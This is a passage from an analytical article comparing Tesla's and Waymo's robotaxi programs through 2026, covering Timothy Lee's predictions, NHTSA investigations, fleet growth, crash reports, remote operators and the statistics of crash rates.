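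Lee made clear that this is speculation, and no company has published enough to settle it. The changes in his thought experiment would also be easier for Waymo than for Tesla. Waymo can remove its encoder if it proves useless, but Tesla would have to add lidar to its cars before its software could use lidar measurements.

### Cameras without lidar

Lee has made fairly modest claims about lidar. He did not discuss it in his May 2024 article, and that October he mentioned it only as an expense that added thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars to each Waymo. In December 2025 he wrote that lidar "helps" Waymo's software locate objects precisely. He also expected Wayve to need additional sources of information that were easier to test, but did not specify lidar. He did not claim in these articles that Tesla could never manage with cameras alone, though some of his readers insisted on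 it.

In *To Lidar or Not To Lidar*, safety researcher Phil Koopman also treats the choice of sensors as part of a larger difference in strategy. He describes Tesla as "swinging for the fences" while Waymo and others advance step by step, with lidar and detailed maps.

An NHTSA investigation, opened in October 2024 after four reported crashes with FSD in poor visibility, offers more direct evidence about Tesla's cameras. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that in the crashes reviewed, FSD had failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or had given no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that an update to the warning system might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA also suspected that gaps in Tesla's data had led the company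 to underreport such crashes.

NHTSA then upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which it estimated would cover 3.2 million cars. The upgrade could eventually lead to a recall, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TTNews. On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by August 12. The agency asked why Tesla had changed a warning about degraded performance from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. It also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considered relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) linked this request to Tesla's decision to remove radar from its cars.

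The title is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that radar would have prevented any of these crashes. Nine crashes among millions of cars also don't give a crash rate, and people crash in glare and fog too. NHTSA alleges a narrower defect than a lack of radar or lidar. It says FSD does not always detect that its cameras can no longer see well enough, or warn the driver in time. This is still a serious problem for Tesla's plan to remove the driver. Waymo's cars can stop and ask for help only because their software detects trouble, and a driverless Tesla would have to detect it too.

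### Maps, remote staff and the supply of cars

Musk has long argued that Waymo's detailed maps would make a national service too expensive. Lee tested this with a rough calculation in Understanding AI. The San Francisco metropolitan area has 43,000 lane-miles of road, so a map would cost $2.15 million if each lane-mile cost $50 to survey and process. The $50 is Lee's guess, which he thought was on the high side, but even at $500, it would cost $21.5 million to map one of the country's most valuable taxi markets.

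Once a service is running, its cars can update the map as they drive, but they also have to cope when it is wrong. Dolgov said that Waymo's cars drove through altered construction zones hundreds if not thousands of times a day. He would not give Lee figures for the cost of maps, but Lee's estimate makes it easy to believe Dolgov's claim that the cost is not a major obstacle. Tesla also uses maps, though less detailed ones. On a divided highway, Lee noticed that his Tesla had the right lane count for the far side of a high wall.

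Lee was less sure about the cost of remote staff. If Waymo's cars needed help constantly, the wages could cancel out the savings from having no drivers. He compared this with Just Walk Out, Amazon's system for shops without checkouts, which reportedly needed about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales in 2022. His best guess was that Waymo did not have this problem, because its cars drove smoothly and it had grown from 10,000 to 50,000 rides a week in nine months. Neither fact is strong evidence, and a company with a rich parent can grow while losing money on every ride. But Lee was right that Tesla would need remote staff too. He had said that hiring them would be a sign that Tesla was serious about robotaxis, and in November 2024 a Tesla job listing showed that it had such a team.

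Tesla's best argument concerned the supply of cars. In September 2024 Karpathy said he thought Tesla was ahead, despite appearances: "Tesla has a software problem. Waymo has a hardware problem." He added that software problems are much easier. Tesla had already sold millions of cars that an update might make driverless, while Waymo had a few hundred Jaguars, which reportedly cost over $100,000 each and needed expensive modifications.

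Lee thought Waymo might run short of cars over the next year or two, giving Tesla an opportunity if it could get its software working in time. Jaguar was about to stop making the model Waymo used, a new American tariff of 100 percent threatened the planned Chinese replacement, and a Hyundai version was years from mass production. But even with enough cars, Tesla would still have to set up depots and local crews city by city, because owners who rented out their Teslas couldn't be expected to leave work to change a tire.

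Later events weakened both halves of Karpathy's argument. Lee reported in Understanding AI that by February 2025, drone footage had shown about 2,000 Jaguars outside a Waymo facility near Phoenix. Musk had also admitted that Tesla would need to replace the computers in cars sold between 2019 and 2023, so Tesla had a hardware problem too. In his October 2025 interview, Karpathy described progress in self-driving as a "march of nines", in which going from 99 to 99.9 percent reliability takes as much work as going from 90 to 99. He estimated that Tesla had managed two or three of these steps in his five years there, which suggests that software was not the easier problem.

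### Lee's predictions

In January 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla would launch a robotaxi service in Austin in June and another in California later in the year. He also forecast that Tesla would "most likely release unsupervised FSD in many regions of the country" by the end of 2025. Lee found the dates for Austin and California optimistic. His main predictions from this period were:

| Date | Lee's prediction | His reasons |
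|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Tesla would not launch a driverless taxi service in the near future | FSD still made mistakes that Waymo's cars would not have made in 2020 |
| May 2024 | When Tesla did go driverless, it would need a gradual rollout like Waymo's, probably one metropolitan area at a time | Mistakes without a driver can be deadly, and each city needs local crews and trained first responders |
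| May 2024 | Driverless cars would need human backup for at least the next few years | Neural networks are very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others |
| October 2024 | Waymo might well offer freeway rides to paying customers within months | It had begun driverless freeway tests in Phoenix and San Francisco |
| February 2025 | Driverless Teslas in many regions were unlikely in 2025 but would not be surprising before 2030 | Other companies had needed many months or years of testing with safety drivers, and entering a new city could take a year or more |

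Lee could be too optimistic about Waymo. In May 2024 he suggested that freeway rides might be only months away, but in February 2025 Waymo was still offering them only to employees.

The boldest prediction about Tesla was that its rollout would be gradual, since Musk had spent years promising that an update would turn customers' cars into robotaxis. Lee saw the plan to start in Austin as a major shift toward Waymo's approach. Musk denied this, telling investors that Tesla was only "putting our toe in the water gently" and that its software already worked beyond Austin.

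## The Austin robotaxis and the safety record, June 2025 to December 2026

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin on June 22, 2025, with about a dozen Model Ys and a safety monitor in each front passenger seat. Clips of the cars' mistakes soon spread on social media, and Lee posted one himself. Over the next two weeks he watched 78 videos by Tesla supporters with early access, covering more than 16 hours of driving and nearly 100 rides. That July he wrote in Understanding AI, "These videos exceeded my expectations."

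Lee noticed eight mistakes, all of which he considered fairly minor. In the best-known case, a car in a left-turn lane jerked its steering wheel back and forth as the car wavered between turning and going straight, then drove the wrong way in the opposite turn lane, with no other cars close by. Three cars slowed or braked needlessly, one of them while heading into the sun. One car let its passengers out in the middle of an intersection and stayed there for another 30 seconds, and another tried to drop someone off in a turn lane. A safety monitor stopped a car behind a reversing UPS vehicle. In a parking lot, a robotaxi's tire touched the car beside it, and the monitor eventually took the wheel.

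Lee rightly didn't present the eight mistakes in 16 hours of video as an error rate. Tesla's supporters chose what to film and post, and he had no comparable videos of Waymo or human drivers. He estimated that the whole fleet had covered fewer than 10,000 miles, while human drivers go hundreds of thousands of miles between serious crashes. The cars stayed within an area of about 30 square miles, and he never saw one exceed 43 miles an hour.

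Lee also could not be sure that the software was driving. A Tesla employee had posted a photograph from launch day that seemed to show a desk with a steering wheel, and Tesla's 2024 job listing for its remote team described operators using a virtual-reality rig to "perform complex and intricate tasks". Another company, Halo, already drove rental cars to customers remotely at up to 25 miles an hour, which would be fast enough for parking lots and many difficult left turns. Lee did not claim that Tesla was doing the same, but he wrote that if people had done much of the driving, Tesla could be quite far from ready to expand.

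His other reason for caution was imitation learning, in which software learns to predict what a human driver would do next. Human drivers provide many examples of ordinary traffic but very few of imminent crashes. Waymo researchers found in a 2022 paper that software trained only this way drove well in common situations but made mistakes in rare or dangerous ones. The software tended to improve when they added reinforcement learning, in which it tries a task and receives a score for the result. Smooth driving in 78 videos therefore reveals little about how a Tesla would react in an emergency.

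This argument also weakens Tesla's claim to a data advantage, since recordings of human driving are less obviously useful for reinforcement learning. In reply, Tesla's supporters could cite Waymo's own June 2025 report that its experimental models improved predictably with more computing power and data. Waymo had used only 500,000 miles of driving, far less than Tesla could collect. Waymo's Anguelov, a co-author of both papers, answered that a car cannot carry a data center or wait long for a decision, which limits the size of the model. Lee's warning applies to Tesla only if the company relies heavily on imitation, and he offered no evidence that it does.

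In July 2025, *'Elon is gambling'* (Hetzner, 2025) described a near-accident in which a car drove toward an oncoming train. Elias Martinez, who runs a community project that tracks FSD's performance, argued that Tesla was nowhere near safe enough to remove its monitors. One incident can't establish a failure rate either, but a collection of mostly uneventful rides could easily miss such a rare failure.

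### From a dozen cars to more than a thousand

Tesla added a Bay Area service with employees aboard in late July 2025. On January 22, 2026, it began removing safety monitors from some Austin cars, although Hurd (2026) reported in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors'* that other cars full of monitors accompanied them. Tesla launched the service in Dallas and Houston in April and greatly expanded its driverless fleet in August. By early September, according to Fortune (2026), it was operating in Austin and five other cities in Texas and Florida and was also using the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA promptly opened an inquiry into Tesla's certification that the Cybercab met federal vehicle standards.

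Estimates of the fleet's size vary widely. In early December, Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* put it at more than 1,300 vehicles, using Robotaxi Tracker, a website that relies on public data and riders' sightings. Hale's (2026) *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* reported that the state had that many registered by late November, but that riders had logged only 518 of them. In September, Lambert's (2026) *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* reported just eight active cars in the city. That count is hard to believe, because Tesla's driverless cars covered nearly a million miles that month.

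Mileage is a better measure. Tesla drove 558,000 driverless miles in its best week by late October, while Waymo averaged 3.9 million a week from April to June. Musk said the race "was never a real contest". Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, explained that Musk had looked only at Austin, where Tesla's 438,000 miles in one October week exceeded Waymo's weekly average of 406,000 in the spring. He was wrong nationally, since Waymo's weekly average was seven times Tesla's best week. But Tesla drove farther in that one week in Austin than its driverless cars had driven anywhere before late July.

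Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). It operated in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). By December, Tesla's Austin service area had grown to include the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park, and the company planned to introduce the Cybercab in Miami on December 10. Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles on December 2, but Kothari could not tell whether this total included miles with a monitor aboard.

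### How Lee's predictions turned out

| Lee's prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| May 2024: no driverless Tesla taxi service in the near future | Correct. Tesla began rides without a monitor 20 months later |
| May 2024: a gradual rollout, probably one metropolitan area at a time | Correct. Tesla started in part of Austin and added cities, and customers' cars still need supervision |
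| May 2024: human backup for at least the next few years | Correct so far. Both companies have remote staff |
| October 2024: Waymo might well offer freeway rides to customers within months | Too optimistic. Waymo had not done so by July 2025 |
| Early 2025: Musk's 2025 dates for Austin and California were optimistic | Mixed. Tesla opened both services on time, but with employees aboard |
| February 2025: driverless Teslas in many regions unlikely in 2025, but no surprise before 2030 | Correct about 2025. By September 2026 Tesla had robotaxis in six cities in two states |
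| July 2025: Waymo would probably reach most of its planned new cities before Tesla | Plausible so far, but not yet settled |

The gradual rollout is Lee's most important correct prediction because Tesla now uses geofences and remote staff, which its supporters had long treated as signs that Waymo's technology was brittle. Musk also missed his own targets for a faster expansion. According to Electrek, he had promised service for half the US population by the end of 2025 and more than 1,000 robotaxis in Austin within a few months of the launch.

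Lee's claim in a September 2025 Understanding AI subtitle that scaling takes "years, not months" has held up less well. Waymo needed almost five years to get from its first commercial city to its second. Tesla followed the same sequence of steps but went from one city to six in about 15 months, and it drove most of its driverless miles in August 2026 or later. Lee had written that Tesla would not necessarily expand as slowly as Waymo had.

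Lee named eight cities that Waymo and Tesla would race to enter: Boston, Philadelphia, New York, Washington, Houston, Dallas, San Antonio and Orlando. He expected Waymo to open in most of them within a couple of years. Waymo grew from six metropolitan areas in February 2026, when Fortune (2026) described both companies' plans, to 15 in October. Tesla's driverless service is still confined to Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions than other states. The totals support Lee's expectation, though they don't show which company arrived first in each city.

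In February 2026, Waymo disclosed that about 70 people oversaw its 3,000 vehicles at any given time, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*. Lee was unsure about the cost of remote staff in 2024, but at one person for every 43 cars, it looks manageable.

Lee's latest substantial article on Tesla appears to be his December 2025 comparison of the two companies' software in Understanding AI. He published it a month before Tesla began removing its monitors, so it doesn't cover the company's driverless record.

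### What 380,000 miles can show

On July 22, 2026, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy told investors that the robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a monitor, with "zero notable incidents" (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). A simple calculation gives the most that anyone could conclude from such a record.

If crashes happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *N* miles is *e*^(−*rN*). Statisticians usually treat a rate as implausible once that chance falls below 5 percent, which happens when *rN* is above about 3. The highest plausible rate after *N* miles without a crash is therefore about 3/*N*. For 380,000 miles, that is one crash per 127,000 miles, so Tesla's record ruled out only rates worse than that.

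Live in the Future, a little-known website, calculated that a human driver would have about a 35 percent chance of the same clean record. This implies that human drivers have roughly one such crash per 360,000 miles. Tesla would have needed almost 1.1 million miles without such a crash to show, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, that its cars had a lower crash rate than human drivers.

The calculation is also limited to the kinds of crash that Tesla chose to call "notable". Tesla later reported three driverless crashes to NHTSA for each of May, June and July, so at least six had happened before Elluswamy spoke. A company that defines the term after seeing the crashes can always define it so that the count is zero.

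### Tesla's crash reports

Federal rules require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. By mid-February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 such crashes in about eight months of service in Austin, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) used an estimated 800,000 miles of driving to calculate a rate of one crash every 57,000 miles.

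Critics compared this rate with that of human drivers, who have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles by TechSpot's figures. On that basis, the robotaxis crashed almost nine times as often. But people don't call the police for every scraped bumper or broken fence, while a robotaxi company has to report many such incidents. TechSpot also estimated that humans crash once every 200,000 miles when unreported crashes are included, which reduces the ratio to about three and a half. Since changing the benchmark removes more than half of the gap, the size of the gap is not very informative. Human averages also include many highway miles, which are safer.

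One bias favors Tesla. A safety monitor was aboard for nearly all of these miles and presumably prevented some crashes, so the software alone would have done worse by an unknown amount.

The reports initially contained few details of what had happened because Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold them as confidential business information. Electrek contrasted this with Waymo, which had published an account of one of its cars hitting a child. Tesla relented in May 2026, and NHTSA released descriptions of all 17 crashes recorded by then.

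The crash descriptions made Tesla look better on the question of fault. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record* relayed a count from a Tesla news account on social media, which found the automated system at least partly at fault in six of the 17 crashes. Thirteen of the 17 caused only property damage, two caused minor injuries, and one of the injured people went to the hospital. In one case, an Austin city bus hit a parked robotaxi, as The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Robotaxis Involved in 14 Crashes in Eight Months* had already noted. It would still be unfair to compare only Tesla's six with all human crashes, because the human total also includes drivers hit by someone else.

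The same descriptions supported Lee's suspicion about remote driving. In July 2025 a robotaxi in Austin could not get moving, and its monitor asked for help. A remote employee took control, sped up, turned left and drove "up the curb and made contact with a metal fence", according to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026). In January 2026 another remote driver hit a construction barricade at 9 miles an hour. Neither car was carrying passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. ArenaEV reported another such collision in July 2026, with a stump in Houston.

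The newest filings run through September 2026. They list 43 robotaxi crashes, 19 with monitors and 24 without, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), published in a newsletter critical of Tesla. One of the crashes without a monitor sent someone to the hospital. Remote employees were driving in five of the 43 crashes, and in four of those the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself. By Motorhead's count, none of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 describes a remote employee driving at the time.

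These five crashes show that Tesla's staff sometimes drive the cars, a practice Waymo says it avoids. They don't show how often this happens, or whether anyone was driving remotely in the videos Lee watched. A service could still be cheap to run if a person occasionally has to steer a stuck car at walking pace, but not if that happens several times an hour.

Tesla's robotaxis seem to be getting safer, if anything, though Motorhead also argues the opposite because driverless crashes rose from three a month to nine in August and six in September. Mileage rose even faster. The driverless cars had covered 380,000 miles by July 22 and nearly two million by the end of September. They had reached a million by early September, according to Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. They crashed about once every 40,000 to 60,000 miles through July and about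 once every 100,000 miles afterward. These rates are based on few crashes, and Tesla may yet file late reports.

Tesla began publishing robotaxi safety figures in October. According to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news brief, Tesla claimed no injuries in 3.1 million miles through October 18, compared with the nine injury crashes expected for human drivers based on police data. The claim is hard to reconcile with the driverless crash that put someone in the hospital. Even so, one injury crash would be a good result if Tesla's benchmark is right and the company reported every injury. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had almost six injury crashes by the end of September, with only about a 2 percent chance of having one or none.

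### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, over a hundred times as many as Tesla's had by the end of September. That is enough driving to count serious crashes directly instead of guessing at their frequency from minor ones.

In its latest comparison, Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (55 fewer). These figures imply that its cars had roughly 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 expected for human drivers, and three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with 58. Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. The pattern also appears in individual cities. In Atlanta, Waymo found 86 percent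 fewer injury crashes over 5.4 million miles, a statistically significant difference.

Lee reviewed the evidence in March 2025, when the total was much smaller, in an Understanding AI article titled *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*.

David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative disagreed, writing in February 2026 that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Equivalent trips are hard to identify because Waymo chooses where its cars go, and its own staff produced the comparison. But the human benchmark for injury crashes would have to be more than five times too high to erase Waymo's advantage. An error that large seems unlikely, at least on the city streets where Waymo has done most of its driving. Even Waymo has driven too few miles for a firm comparison of death rates,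 because American roads have only a little over one death per 100 million miles.

The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, made two more specific complaints in *Autonomously Unsafe?* (November 2026). It objected that Waymo's statistics left out crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, but Waymo publishes those separately, reporting 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86 percent fewer with cyclists. The group also said that the figures relied on outdated versions of the system, which is a fairer point. Waymo is now introducing the Ojai, a car made by the Chinese company Zeekr with a new generation of Waymo's technology (pictured in Nusca's *What California regulators want from Waymo*, 2026). The older Jaguars' record is good evidence about Waymo's methods but only indirect evidence about the new car.

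Waymo has also had trouble on freeways. In November 2026 California barred its driverless taxis from them after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to pass a rolling police roadblock.
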